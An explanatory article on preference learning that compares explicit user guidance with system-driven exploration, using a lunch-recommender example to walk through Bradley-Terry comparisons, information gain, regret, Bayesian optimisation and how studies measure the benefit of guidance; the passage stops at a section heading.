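# User guidance compared with system exploration in learning preferences

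## Two ways for a system to learn what someone wants

Preference learning is the part of machine learning concerned with working out what a person wants so that a system can act on it, such as which videos to list on a homepage, how closely a car should follow the one in front, or where to send someone for lunch. Almost nobody can write down everything they want in advance, but a system can learn the rest in two ways. One is explicit guidance, where the user deliberately gives information about what they want or why, beyond judging the options shown. The other is autonomous exploration, where the system chooses which alternatives to try or show and learns from the user's reactions.

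Users' reactions are plentiful but hard to interpret. In *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true, and watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons. Feeds have also begun to take instructions. Since October 2026, Facebook has let users describe their interests in their own words, and it combines these descriptions with the signals it already had. In *Want more control over your YouTube homepage?*, Carson (2026) describes YouTube's custom feeds, which let people search for exactly what they want to see there. Such statements are often highly informative but typically sparse, according to Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of assistants built on language models.

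### A lunch recommender

Take an app that proposes somewhere to eat each working day. It stores three features of every place, each on a scale from 0 to 1: price, distance from the office and spiciness. What it lacks is the user's utility function, a rule that scores each option by how much the user values it. The usual form is a weighted sum:

U = w·φ = w₁ × price + w₂ × distance + w₃ × spiciness

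Here φ is the list of feature values for one place and w is the list of weights for one user. Weights of −4 on price and −1 on distance describe a user for whom a quarter of the price range matters as much as the whole distance range. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the order of the restaurants unchanged, so the app only has to learn how much of one feature the user would trade for another.

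Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) use the same formula for robots in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*. Roboticists call it the reward function, and φ summarises a whole movement. The formula is restrictive because a weighted sum of these three features cannot represent a hard budget or a taste for hot food only on Fridays. It also leaves out anything nobody thought to list, such as noise.

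### What one comparison teaches

A comparison shows two options and asks which the user prefers. People answer inconsistently when the options are close, so learning methods treat the answer as a matter of probability. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, ties that probability to the difference in utility:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(A) − U(B)]))

The user is 50% likely to pick either of two options with equal utility, and 88% likely to pick an option that leads by two units. The app keeps a probability for each candidate set of weights w. After each answer, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance that a user with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

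Suppose the app considers only three kinds of user, all equally likely at the start. It gives the user a choice between a noodle bar (price 0.2, distance 0.7, spiciness 0.2) and a curry house (0.7, 0.2, 0.7), and the user picks the noodle bar.

| What the user mainly minds | Weights (price, distance, spiciness) | Noodle bar's lead in utility | Chance of picking it | Belief before | Belief after |
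|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −4, −1, −1 | 2 | 88% | 33% | 43% |
| Distance | −1, −4, −1 | −1 | 27% | 33% | 13% |
| Spiciness | −1, −1, −4 | 2 | 88% | 33% | 43% |

The answer makes distance a less likely explanation, since a user who hated walking would probably have chosen the nearer curry house. But the noodle bar was both cheaper and milder, so price and spiciness are equally likely explanations, and repeating the same question would not show which one matters to the user.

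### One bit, or a reason

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A two-way answer can carry at most one bit, and most carry less because the app could partly predict the answer and people make mistakes. By the formula that Biyik and colleagues use to pick questions, the lunch comparison was expected to provide 0.28 bits, while identifying one of three equally likely candidates takes 1.58 bits.

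The ceiling sets a minimum on the number of questions. According to *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), ranking n objects with d dimensions by a person's preferences takes a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to 2d·log₂n. For 64 restaurants and three features, that expression comes to 36, though unlucky arrangements can need at least n − 1 questions. An app that only has to find one good lunch doesn't need a complete ranking, so the bound overstates its task. On the other hand, real weights lie on a continuous scale and are not limited to three candidates. For that reason, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, call learning from comparisons alone very inefficient. They add that comparisons work well once the learner is in roughly the right region, but that getting there is slow.

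Now suppose the user explains the choice by saying the curry house was "too expensive". This identifies the feature that matters and whether the user wants more or less of it. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, model naming a feature much as they model making a choice. A person is more likely to name a feature if it contributes more to the difference in utility between the two options. Applying that model to "price" after the comparison, using the size of each weight, raises the price candidate from 43% to 77% and lowers spiciness, which had been tied with it, to 17%.

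The direction is most useful for a feature like spiciness, where the app can't assume that less is better, because "too mild" and "too hot" call for opposite corrections. Three features with two directions make six possible remarks, which raises the most information a remark can carry to about 2.6 bits. But "too expensive" doesn't tell the app how much further the user would walk to save the money. It also takes longer to say. *ProCompNav* (2026), a paper on robots that look for a particular object, reports that 20 people took a median of 9.25 seconds to give open-ended answers and 2.69 seconds to give yes-or-no ones, and that all 20 preferred yes-or-no.

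### What exploration costs the user

An app exploits what it has learned when it proposes the place it currently estimates to be best, and explores when it proposes something else to learn more. *The Price of Incentivizing Exploration* (2020) describes the tension between exploration and exploitation as one between acquiring new information and using it to choose better.

The user who picked the noodle bar without giving a reason may mainly mind price or mainly mind spiciness, and the noodle bar scores −1.7 in either case. To find out which, the app needs to try a restaurant whose score differs between the two cases, such as a taqueria that is cheap, fairly near and very hot (price 0.1, distance 0.3, spiciness 0.9). The taqueria scores −1.6 if the user mainly minds price and −4.0 if the user mainly minds spiciness. Given the app's current beliefs, the noodle bar has an expected utility of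 −1.9 and the taqueria −2.7, so sending the user to the taqueria leaves the user 0.8 units worse off on average. What the app learns is useful later, when the noodle bar is shut and the choice is between the taqueria and an expensive, mild bistro at the same distance (price 0.9, distance 0.3, spiciness 0.1). Picking correctly there is worth 2.4 units more than picking wrongly.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018) treats exploration as a burden on the current user for the benefit of future users. In a lunch app for one person, the same person bears the burden and benefits later, which is fairer but doesn't improve the lunch they get while the app is exploring. The paper also finds conditions under which enough natural variety in the data makes deliberate exploration unnecessary. For the lunch app, menus and prices that change on their own would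 provide some of that variety.

On a large commercial platform, the drawbacks of exploration appear sooner than its benefits. Su, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, note that ordinary A/B tests, which compare two versions of a service on different users, often show that exploration leaves engagement flat or lower. They had to design new experiments on a large short-video platform to measure the long-term gain. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, used logs of film ratings and music listening to look for the point at which more novelty stops helping a given user. The benefit often flattened or turned negative, and this happened sooner for users with short histories, who are the users a system has most to learn about.

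The evidence that exploration hurts users is weaker here than it sounds, though. Utility was measured partly by whether a recommendation matched what the person later picked in the log, and an unfamiliar item the person never saw is very unlikely to match.

Besides producing poor options, system exploration takes up the time of the person who has to judge them. A person teaching a robot by comparisons watches two movements for every answer, and often waits while the computer works out the next pair. Biyik and colleagues report that participants in the study by Palan and colleagues raised concerns about the speed.

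One reason for a system to explore, even when the user could explain what they want, is that people can be wrong about their own tastes. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think they want a self-driving car to drive the way they do, when they actually want a more defensive one. Someone who says they hate spicy food may never have had a good curry, and if the app relied only on their guidance, it would never test whether they like one.

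### The spectrum from guidance to exploration

*Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2007) places earlier work on machines that learn from people on a spectrum from guidance to exploration. Learners at the guidance end learn only with a person's help, for instance by copying demonstrations. They explore little or not at all, and the teacher has to know precisely how to perform the task. Learners at the exploration end try actions for themselves while a person gives rewards or advice. They don't need the teacher's undivided attention, but they often make too little use of what the teacher could tell them.

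Thomaz and Breazeal objected that each system tended to keep the constant level of human involvement its designers had chosen. A lunch app that relied only on guidance would have nothing to propose until the user filled in a form. If it relied only on exploration, it would keep sending curries to someone willing to explain the problem. Thomaz and Breazeal's own robot explored by itself and took suggestions when a person offered them. Two years later, Thomaz and Cakmak restated the point in *Social Learning Mechanisms for Robots* with children as the model, since children learn on their own and accomplish more when a teacher is around. Designers then have to decide how much a system should rely on its teacher, or require of them, at a given moment.

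The spectrum is useful for seeing what a fixed design gives up, but it is a rather crude way to classify systems. For example, a robot that learns from a person rewarding its attempts all day falls at the exploration end, even though the person does a great deal of work.

### Who picks, who starts and how much the user says

One problem with a single scale from user guidance to system exploration is that it combines three design choices that can vary separately: who picks the options, how much the user says about them, and who starts the exchange. The lunch app could have any of these conversations with a user.

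| Exchange | Who picks the options | What the user says | Who starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The app asks "Noodle bar or curry house?" | App | A choice | App |
| The app asks the same question and adds "Why?" | App | A choice and a reason | App |
| The user types "too expensive" under a suggestion | App | A reason | User |
| The user writes "somewhere cheap, I don't mind walking" | App | A description | User |
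| The app asks "Where did you eat best this month?" | User | An example | App |
| The user says "Try the new Korean place tomorrow" | User | An option to try | User |

A user can tell a system a lot about what they want without controlling the options. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) presents a recommender that accepts free-form requests, such as one for posts that are funny but not mean, but the system still picks every post. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, contrasts a comparison, where the robot chooses both movements, with a demonstration, where the robot is passive and the person produces a movement from scratch. The person giving a demonstration has full control of the example but doesn't have to explain what made it good. An advantage of letting the system choose the options is that it can direct its questions to where its uncertainty is greatest.

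*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and identifies nine dimensions of feedback, several of which divide it by how much the user says. It distinguishes between evaluating a result, telling the system what to do, and describing a general rule. It also distinguishes remarks about one instance from remarks about a feature. "I didn't like that curry" is about a single lunch, whereas "I don't like paying more than ten pounds" applies to every restaurant in town.

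How the system should interpret feedback also depends on who initiates it. An app that asks for feedback chooses which lunches get rated, whereas users who volunteer it choose the lunches themselves. Metz and colleagues warn that optional ratings tend to reflect either a very good or a very bad experience. When feedback is voluntary, silence is also evidence, and a system may interpret it as agreement. A lunch app that did so would have to allow for users who were just busy.

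A system can also ask for explicit guidance before the user volunteers any. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) describes a system for people with only a vague idea of what they want. It opens with an observation drawn from their viewing habits, offers options to click, and then narrows those options. The paper argues that someone who would never type "outdoor photography" into a search box will happily click on "Surprise me".

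## How the benefit of guidance is measured

A lunch app that asks "Why?" after each choice should need fewer choices to learn what the user likes. Learning may still take longer overall, because each answer takes more time. Researchers measure the benefit of guidance in several ways, and in a single experiment guidance can improve the result on one measure and worsen it on another.

### Questions and seconds

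The simplest measure is the number of questions a system needs to reach a target, such as predicting 75% of a person's judgements correctly. This number does not include how long each question takes. The comparison between methods also depends on the target, since a method that reaches 75% first may never reach 90%.

Here is a made-up example. Suppose the app could learn a user's weights from 20 plain comparisons at 8 seconds each, or from 10 comparisons with a reason attached at 20 seconds each. Asking for reasons halves the number of questions, but the plain comparisons take 160 seconds and the explained ones take 200. In general, if N is the number of questions and t is the seconds per question:

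speed-up in time = (N_plain / N_explained) × (t_plain / t_explained)

In the example this is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and a value below 1 means that guidance slows learning down. Giving reasons halves the number of questions, so it saves time only if an explained answer takes less than 16 seconds, which is twice as long as a plain one. Open-ended answers in the ProCompNav study took about 3.4 times as long as yes-or-no answers, so they would save time only if they cut the number of questions by a factor of more than about 3.4.

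A similar result appears when response times are modelled on those of real people. In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to tell which words people find positive or negative. The system could ask for a label on one word, ask which of four words was the most positive or negative (plus a label for that word), or ask for a ranking of all four with a line between positive and negative. Simulated annotators gave the answers. The totals below are the paper's question counts multiplied by its seconds per question.

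| Question | Questions to reach 75% accuracy | Seconds per question | Total time | Speed-up in questions | Speed-up in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1,310 | 4.4 | 95 min | – | – |
| Pick one of four and label it | 468 | 6.5 | 51 min | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Rank four and divide them | 191 | 17.3 | 55 min | 6.9 | 1.7 |

Ranking needs by far the fewest questions, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. Yet the study's estimate of information gained per second is higher for ranking than for picking at any given list length, so bits per second is not a safe substitute for timing the whole task. Picking from ten words reduced the error more per question than picking from three, but less per minute.

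### Quality over time

A learning curve plots how well a system predicts someone's preferences against the number of questions or the time spent. The number of questions needed to reach a target gives one point on that curve, and the quality after a fixed time gives another. Measuring at five minutes shows what a user will get for that much effort, but not how the method performs later. A method that takes four minutes to set up may do poorly at five minutes and excellently at twenty.

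The area under the learning curve uses every point. If q(t) is the quality of the predictions after t minutes and the test lasts T minutes, then:

area = ∫₀ᵀ [q(t) − q(0)] dt

Suppose two methods both raise accuracy by 10 percentage points in five minutes. One climbs steadily for the first minute and then stops improving, so the area under its accuracy-gain curve is 45 point-minutes. The other climbs steadily for all five minutes, and its area is 25. This measure favors early gains, which makes sense for a system that people use while it is still learning. But the same area can describe very different curves, including one that rises quickly and then gets worse.

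*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) used this measure in a study where OpenAI's GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes. The topics were which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable and which email addresses are valid. The study defined q as the average probability that the model assigned to the answers people later gave on new examples. GPT-4's questions did better than descriptions people wrote unaided in 7 of 10 settings by area, and in 6 of 10 by final score. The researchers subtracted the time people spent waiting for the model, so the results isolate the value of the questions but don't show what a user would experience.

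The size of the reported benefit also depends on which result is used as the headline. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns from comparisons after a person has given it imperfect demonstrations. They corrected the robot's starting beliefs about the features that the demonstrations had taught badly, and report a gain of up to 30.8% in simulation. That figure comes from one set-up after four questions. Averaged over all 20 set-ups, the gain was 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

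### What counts as having learned

All these curves need a score for quality. Regret is the utility the user loses because the system did not choose their best option:

regret = U(best option) − U(option the system picks)

Here U uses the user's true weights. Researchers can measure regret at the end of learning or add it up over every decision along the way. Only the total includes the poor lunches that an exploring app serves while it learns.

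A different approach is to check the weights themselves. Cosine similarity measures whether the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w* point in the same direction:

similarity = (ŵ · w*) / (‖ŵ‖ ‖w*‖)

It equals 1 when the weights are in the same proportions and −1 when they are exactly opposed. It does not depend on the overall size of the weights, which has no effect on anyone's order of preference.

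The two scores can lead to very different judgements of the same estimate. Suppose the lunch user mainly minds price, with weights of −4, −1 and −1, while the app estimates that they mainly mind spiciness, with weights of −1, −1 and −4. The similarity is 0.5. When the bistro is shut, the app picks the noodle bar, and the user loses only 0.1 units compared with the taqueria. When the bistro is open, the app picks it, and the user loses 2.4 units. The app's estimate is equally wrong on both days, but regret is large only when the bistro is open.

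In a driving simulation by Bıyık, 20 well-chosen comparisons produced a similarity of only 0.77, yet the car's behaviour earned 97% of the best possible reward. Replacing each choice with a slider, which shows how strongly someone prefers an option, raised the similarity to 0.86 and the reward to 100%. The slider's benefit looks larger when measured by similarity than by reward, because the reward was already close to its maximum.

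Regret and similarity both require the true weights, which no real person can supply. Merker and colleagues therefore gave participants preferences to follow, such as keeping a coffee mug upright and away from a laptop. This lets the researchers score results against a known answer, but participants are following instructions rather than their own preferences.

Another way to measure the benefit is to let users judge the result. In a blind choice, each person sees the behaviour learned with guidance beside the behaviour learned without it, and picks one without knowing which is which. This matters because people who have put effort into explaining their preferences may want the guided version to be better. The method doesn't measure the size of the improvement, since a 90% majority could reflect a small difference that nearly everyone notices. It also covers only the situations users are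 shown.

User judgements can miss real differences in what a system has learned. When Bıyık had people teach a robot to serve drinks, predictions of their later answers were significantly better with sliders than with comparisons. But people's ratings of the movements the robot finally chose did not differ significantly between the two methods. People rated each movement right after answering the questions that had produced it, so the test was not blind.

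### Effort

Time in seconds is the most objective measure of effort, but some researchers assume how much effort each kind of answer takes. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) assigns 1 unit to a comparison, 2 to its own two-step form of feedback and k to a ranking of k items, and then compares these units with measured times. The figure for rankings seems about right, since ranking four words in the word study took roughly four times as long as labelling one. Picking one word out of four took only 1.5 times as long as labelling one, so the length of a list is a poor guide to effort unless the person has to rank the whole list.

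Workload scores measure how demanding a task felt. On the NASA-TLX questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. Studies often average the six ratings, which can hide where the effort lies. Merker and colleagues compared 12 people who answered comparison questions with 12 others who taught a robot by moving its arm. Average workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for moving the arm, but most of the gap came from physical demand, which was 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for moving the arm. Without physical demand, the averages were 20.1 and 22.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparisons took less physical effort, but there is little sign that they took much less mental effort.

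Measuring only elapsed time can miss differences in reported effort, because some tasks are more tiring than others that take equally long. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, everyone had five minutes, but people generally found answering the model's questions less mentally demanding than writing a description from scratch.

Users can also find extra effort worthwhile. In *Designing interfaces for explicit preference elicitation* (Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues, 2012), 32 people entered their holiday preferences in eight ways and rated each way for effort and liking on seven-point scales. They rated the effort of judging whole holidays with a button that displays an adjustable facial expression at 3.9, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary rating scale, but liked the two about equally. The researchers suspected that people accept more effort when it lets them express more, but said the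 button may just have been more entertaining.

People's behavior when detail is optional may be more informative than their self-reports. In a second experiment by Pommeranz and colleagues, 41 people rated songs and pictures of celebrities. They had to give a thumbs up, thumbs down or neutral answer, and could then add stars, an expression and finally free text. Most ratings included only the required answer, and text was the least used option. People added more detail when they had an opinion, or when they owned the song or something by the celebrity. A study that pays participants to explain every choice is therefore likely to collect more guidance than a real app would.

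Dropout, the extreme case, shows that people found the effort intolerable, and it also distorts every other measure. If a tiresome version of an app drives away the impatient users, the patient ones who remain may give it good scores. Researchers can detect this only if they report how many people started and finished each version.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test of guidance changes only the guidance. Evaluators first choose whether to give both systems the same number of answers or the same amount of time. Using the same number of answers measures how much a system learns from each one, while using the same amount of time measures whether guidance is worth the user's time. A guided system can do better with the same number of answers but lose that advantage when given the same amount of time, as in the example with 20 comparisons.

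Both systems also need to start with the same prior knowledge. If the guided lunch app starts with the information that most people prefer cheap food, some of its lead doesn't come from the user's guidance. Merker and colleagues separated these effects by testing all four combinations of two changes on 12 people. The first change corrected the robot's starting beliefs. The second added a note before the questions that named the feature the robot was unsure about and asked people to concentrate on it. After ten answers per task, each change had improved what the robot learned, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. If the study had compared only the full system with the plain one, gains from better starting beliefs could have been attributed to the note. Because the note passes information from the robot to the person, the study measures the value of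 directing a user's attention, not of hearing their reasons.

The learning algorithm can also affect the measured benefit. In the driving simulation, Bıyık treated an ordinary comparison as a slider with only three positions, so that both formats used the same model of human error. Otherwise, sliders might have performed better just because their model was better.

The test has to use new options, or a system could do well by memorising the answers it has already received. Merker and colleagues set aside a fifth of their 50,000 robot movements for testing, and Bıyık asked each participant ten further questions. Those ten questions used sliders, which might have favoured the system that had learned from sliders, so Bıyık's dissertation also includes results from a test with both formats.

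Even a test on new options assumes that the user had a preference before anyone asked. Pommeranz and colleagues review evidence that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the form of the question influences the result. A long conversation might therefore change the answers it is supposed to predict. Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people who had talked to the model with those of people who had only written a description, and found no such shift.

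### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so much of the evidence on preference learning comes from simulated users, which are programs that answer from a known utility function or a stated profile. They make regret and similarity easy to calculate and allow much larger experiments. Bıyık tested each method on 284 simulated users in the driving task, but the two robot studies had 18 and 14 human participants.

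A typical simulated user makes mistakes, usually at random and mostly between options of similar value. But it always has a clear preference, boredom doesn't affect its answers, and any reasons it gives for its choices are correct. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Ou, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) points out that real people may have no preference between two options, may change their objective partway through, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. None of the nine optimisation methods the paper lists allows for a user having no preference. In the paper's own study of 360 people, every interface had an "I don't know" button.

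People also misstate preferences they do have. One participant in the study by Li and colleagues wrote that email addresses should end in .com or co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. On that topic, the model made slightly worse predictions with users' written descriptions than with no information about the user, although the researchers note this could be noise. A simulated user that described its own utility function correctly would never make this mistake, so simulations can easily overstate the value of guidance.

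Simulations can also understate the benefit of guidance. When Merker and colleagues added their attention note in simulation, it brought no lasting gain. With one badly taught feature, performance rose early and then fell, and a robot with uncorrected beliefs ended up worse off than if it had given no note. The same kind of note clearly helped real people. The results probably differed because the simulated user already weighed every feature perfectly, so telling it to look at one feature only discarded information. The note was meant to help real people, who can't attend to everything at once.

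Better simulations are based more closely on real behaviour. The simulated annotators in the word study drew their answers from the distribution of ratings that people had given, so they reproduced some human disagreement. A language model can also play the user. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 short invented biographies and found that it simulated people well in tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in one about the ethics of stealing bread.

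### The same experiment with people and with GPT-4o

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, ran a similar experiment on both kinds of participant. A system summarised Wikipedia articles, and the participant edited each summary to suit a particular audience, such as young children watching television or busy managers. One version of the system ignored the edits. Another received the last five pairs of original and edited summaries as examples, and a third kept a written list of preferences inferred from the edits. If the system was learning, later summaries should have needed less editing. The main measure was BERTScore, which rated how similar in meaning each summary was to its edited version.

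In the simulation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both ran the system and acted as the participant. It worked through 20 articles for each of four audiences, three times with each version of the system. After one article, both versions that learned from edits outperformed the version that ignored them, but they did not improve further.

For the human experiment, Gröner and Chiou recruited 76 people, gave them ten articles each and used two audiences. Sixty-four people finished, and the researchers excluded 18 who took under five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, which left 30. Summaries did not improve significantly from first to last for the 9 people whose edits the system ignored, or for the 13 whose edits it used as examples. They did improve for the 8 people in the written-list group, but everyone in that group seemed to be just cutting sentences. That version was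 also slower to load, and the exclusions removed a disproportionate share of its participants, so the people left may have been the ones who made the least effort. Gröner and Chiou concluded that learning from the edits had brought no benefit, the opposite of what the simulation had indicated.

This may be because GPT-4o edited the summaries differently from people. For the children's audience, its revised summaries averaged 157 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 88 for those that people revised. The model's style was also more extreme and more consistent, which made it easier to learn. People often made the smallest change they could accept. This undermines the measure as well as the simulation, because an unedited summary could mean either that the system had learned the user's style or that the user was tired. People's ratings of how well the summaries suited the audience correlated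 only 0.37 with BERTScore.

The human result is weak evidence that learning from edits doesn't work. With 8 to 13 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the learning methods were simplified versions of published ones. The simulation also relied on a single model that is now two years old. The human result is much better evidence that a system can look good because a simulated user's preferences are unusually easy to learn.

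## Letting the system choose what to try

A lunch app that explores by itself repeats four steps. It models the user's utility from their reactions so far, scores every possible next option, shows the one with the highest score, and updates the model with the new reaction. If the score were only the expected utility, the app could keep showing the first decent lunch it found, so the score also has to be higher when the app is less certain of an option's utility.

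Bayesian optimisation is the best-known method of this kind. It keeps a probabilistic model of an unknown function, here the user's utility, and uses the model to pick the next point to test. According to *Efficient Human-in-the-Loop Optimization via Priors Learned from User Models* (2025), it needs fewer user evaluations than other approaches, and researchers have used it for exoskeletons, haptic displays and design tools. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar options have similar values. It gives every option an expected value and an uncertainty, which is smallest near the options the user has already tried. An acquisition function combines the two into a score.

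### One round with the lunch app

Suppose the app is trying to find out how spicy a user likes their lunch, and the user rates each lunch out of 10. Before any ratings, the app expects every dish to get a 5, give or take 2. It assumes that the user's liking for two dishes has a correlation of 0.61 if they are 0.25 apart on the spiciness scale, and 0.14 if they are 0.5 apart. It also allows for a random error of about 0.5 in each rating. So far the user has given 7 to a noodle soup (spiciness 0.2) and 4 to a vindaloo (0.9). A common acquisition function is:

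score = expected rating + κ × uncertainty

Here κ sets how much the app values exploring. Four dishes are available today.

| Dish (spiciness) | Expected rating | Uncertainty | Score if κ = 1 | Score if κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noodle soup again (0.2) | 6.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.9 |
| Korma (0.3) | 6.7 | 0.9 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| Rogan josh (0.5) | 5.7 | 1.7 | 7.3 | 9.0 |
| Jalfrezi (0.8) | 4.2 | 0.9 | 5.1 | 6.0 |

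With κ = 1, the app explores cautiously and serves the korma. With κ = 2, it serves the rogan josh, even though that dish's expected rating is 1.2 points lower than the soup's. If the user gives the rogan josh an 8, its expected rating rises from 5.7 to 7.8 and its uncertainty falls from 1.7 to 0.5. The expected ratings of the korma and the jalfrezi also rise, to 7.6 and 4.9, although the user has eaten neither.

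The weighted sum from the first section could never have found this user's taste for medium heat, because its score can only rise or fall steadily as heat increases. A Gaussian process is more flexible, but the number of trials it needs grows with the number of features. *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2026) allows two trials plus ten for every adjustable parameter in its benchmarks, which would be 32 lunches for an app with three features.

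The system's first few choices are likely to be the worst. Liao, Streli and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, point out that an optimiser with no prior knowledge has to sample widely and may give users very poor settings. To address this, they start each new user with a model trained on earlier users. On a virtual reality keyboard, typing performance improved and the search took less time as the number of earlier users grew. Asking the user for guidance is therefore only one way to shorten this early sampling, and a system with plenty of past users may need guidance less.

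### Ratings, comparisons and toast

The example relied on ratings, which are awkward data. Ou and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at absolute judgements, and that the standard they apply can drift from one rating to the next. Preferential Bayesian optimisation replaces the ratings with comparisons. The version in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) models each answer as:

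P(A preferred to B) = Φ([f(A) − f(B)] / (√2 σ))

Here f is the unknown utility, σ is the size of the random error in the user's judgement, and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This gives an S-shaped curve very like the Bradley–Terry one, and the rest of the loop stays the same.

Comparisons are easier to answer, but the optimiser needs more of them, and one comparison may require two trials. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) gives the example of a search for the best avocado toast recipe, where every question involves eating toast. Its method compares each new candidate with an existing one, so each question requires one new slice instead of two.

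Showing several options at once also gets more from each round. If a user picks the best of four designs, the optimiser learns that it beats the other three, and *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* (2025) notes that this speeds up the search. Ou and colleagues tested six interfaces on 360 people and recommended letting users rank several options together and show how far apart they are. They also warn that longer lists increase the workload and can lead to worse decisions.

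### Choosing questions for what they teach

Bayesian optimisation usually looks for one good option. If the app will have to choose among restaurants that haven't opened yet, it is more useful to learn the user's weights. Active query selection does this by choosing the next question because its answer is expected to be the most informative. The usual measure is:

expected information gain = H(now) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

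H is the entropy, which measures in bits how widely the app's probabilities are spread over the candidate users. The sum is over the possible answers.

In the first section's example, the user's choice of the noodle bar left price and spiciness as equally likely explanations. Asking the same question again would provide 0.15 bits of information on average. Asking the user to choose between the cheap, hot taqueria and the expensive, mild bistro would provide 0.51 bits, because someone who minds price would pick the taqueria 92% of the time and someone who minds spiciness only 8% of the time. The user can also answer from the menus, which is far less trouble for them than trying the taqueria.

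A question can be informative without being useful, because the gain measures how much the app learns about the weights, and some of that knowledge may never change which lunch it recommends.

### How much better questions help

The usual test of active query selection lets two systems ask the same number of questions, with one choosing its questions and the other asking random ones. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) ran this test with 960 people in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*. Their method, UserAlign, starts with a fixed pool of AI-generated answers to a request such as "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" Each question asks the participant to choose between the current best guess and the answer that could still beat it by the most. To learn faster, UserAlign treats every choice as error-free and discards any set of weights inconsistent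 with it. At the end, participants compared the selected answer with the AI model's default answer.

For food, people answering for themselves preferred the selected answer 85.8% of the time after ten of UserAlign's comparisons, and 76.7% after ten random ones. They preferred an answer picked blindly from the pool 43.8% of the time. Ten random comparisons therefore added about 33 percentage points, and choosing the comparisons well added another 9. With 120 people in each group, that 9-point gap is close to the largest that chance could plausibly produce. For images, the gap after 20 comparisons was only 3 points (82.4% against 79.2%), which could easily be chance. The gaps were 11 and 8.5 points when participants played an assigned character, which probably gave them more consistent preferences than their own taste did.

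*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) describes a method for image generation that plans its questions before the user answers any. Each question shows four images, chosen to differ from one another as much as possible in the features that define a style, since a choice between near-identical images reveals little about the user's preferences. The planned questions led to 60.4% accuracy in predicting new choices, compared with 51.1% for random questions and 25% for guessing.

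That took 300 choices, in 50 rounds of six, and the "user" was GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that followed a one-line description of a style. At ten seconds a choice, a person would need 50 minutes. The gain also varied widely between styles. Planned questions beat random ones by 28 points for cyberpunk images but lost by 23 points for forest images, and they did worse in three of the ten styles. With results this varied, ten styles are too few to be confident of an average gain.

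The system in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) needed far fewer questions because it had data from other people. Twenty participants judged the same 600 pairs of AI-generated app screens, and the system models each new user as a weighted mixture of these earlier ones. Every answer raises the weight of the earlier users who would have agreed with it, and the system picks the question with the highest expected information gain. After eight comparisons, which take two to three minutes, it was 62.05% accurate on new pairs, compared with 59.80% for the best rival method with the same eight answers.

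But Peng and colleagues' method was already 61.12% accurate before it asked any questions. The eight questions added less than one percentage point, and most of the method's advantage came from data on other people's preferences. Its lead over the best rival doesn't measure the value of choosing questions well, either, because both methods learned from the same questions.

| Task | Questions | Who answered | Score | Baseline |
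|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food suggestions (Pădurean and colleagues) | 10 comparisons | People | 85.8% preferred to default | 76.7%, random questions |
| Game characters and other images (Pădurean and colleagues) | 20 comparisons | People | 82.4% preferred to default | 79.2%, random questions |
| Image styles (Schacht and colleagues) | 300 choices among four | GPT-4.1-mini | 60.4% of choices predicted | 51.1%, random questions |
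| App screens (Peng and colleagues) | 8 comparisons | People | 62.05% of choices predicted | 59.80%, rival method with the same answers |

Small gains in prediction can still lead to results that people notice. In a second experiment by Peng and colleagues, 12 new users answered eight questions each and then compared newly generated screens. The screens the method selected won 60.35% of their comparisons. Screens that a language model selected from the same candidates, using a description the user had written, won 50.9%. The experiment didn't test the method without the eight questions, so it can't show whether the improvement came from them or from the data on earlier users.

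### Forty novice designers and an optimiser

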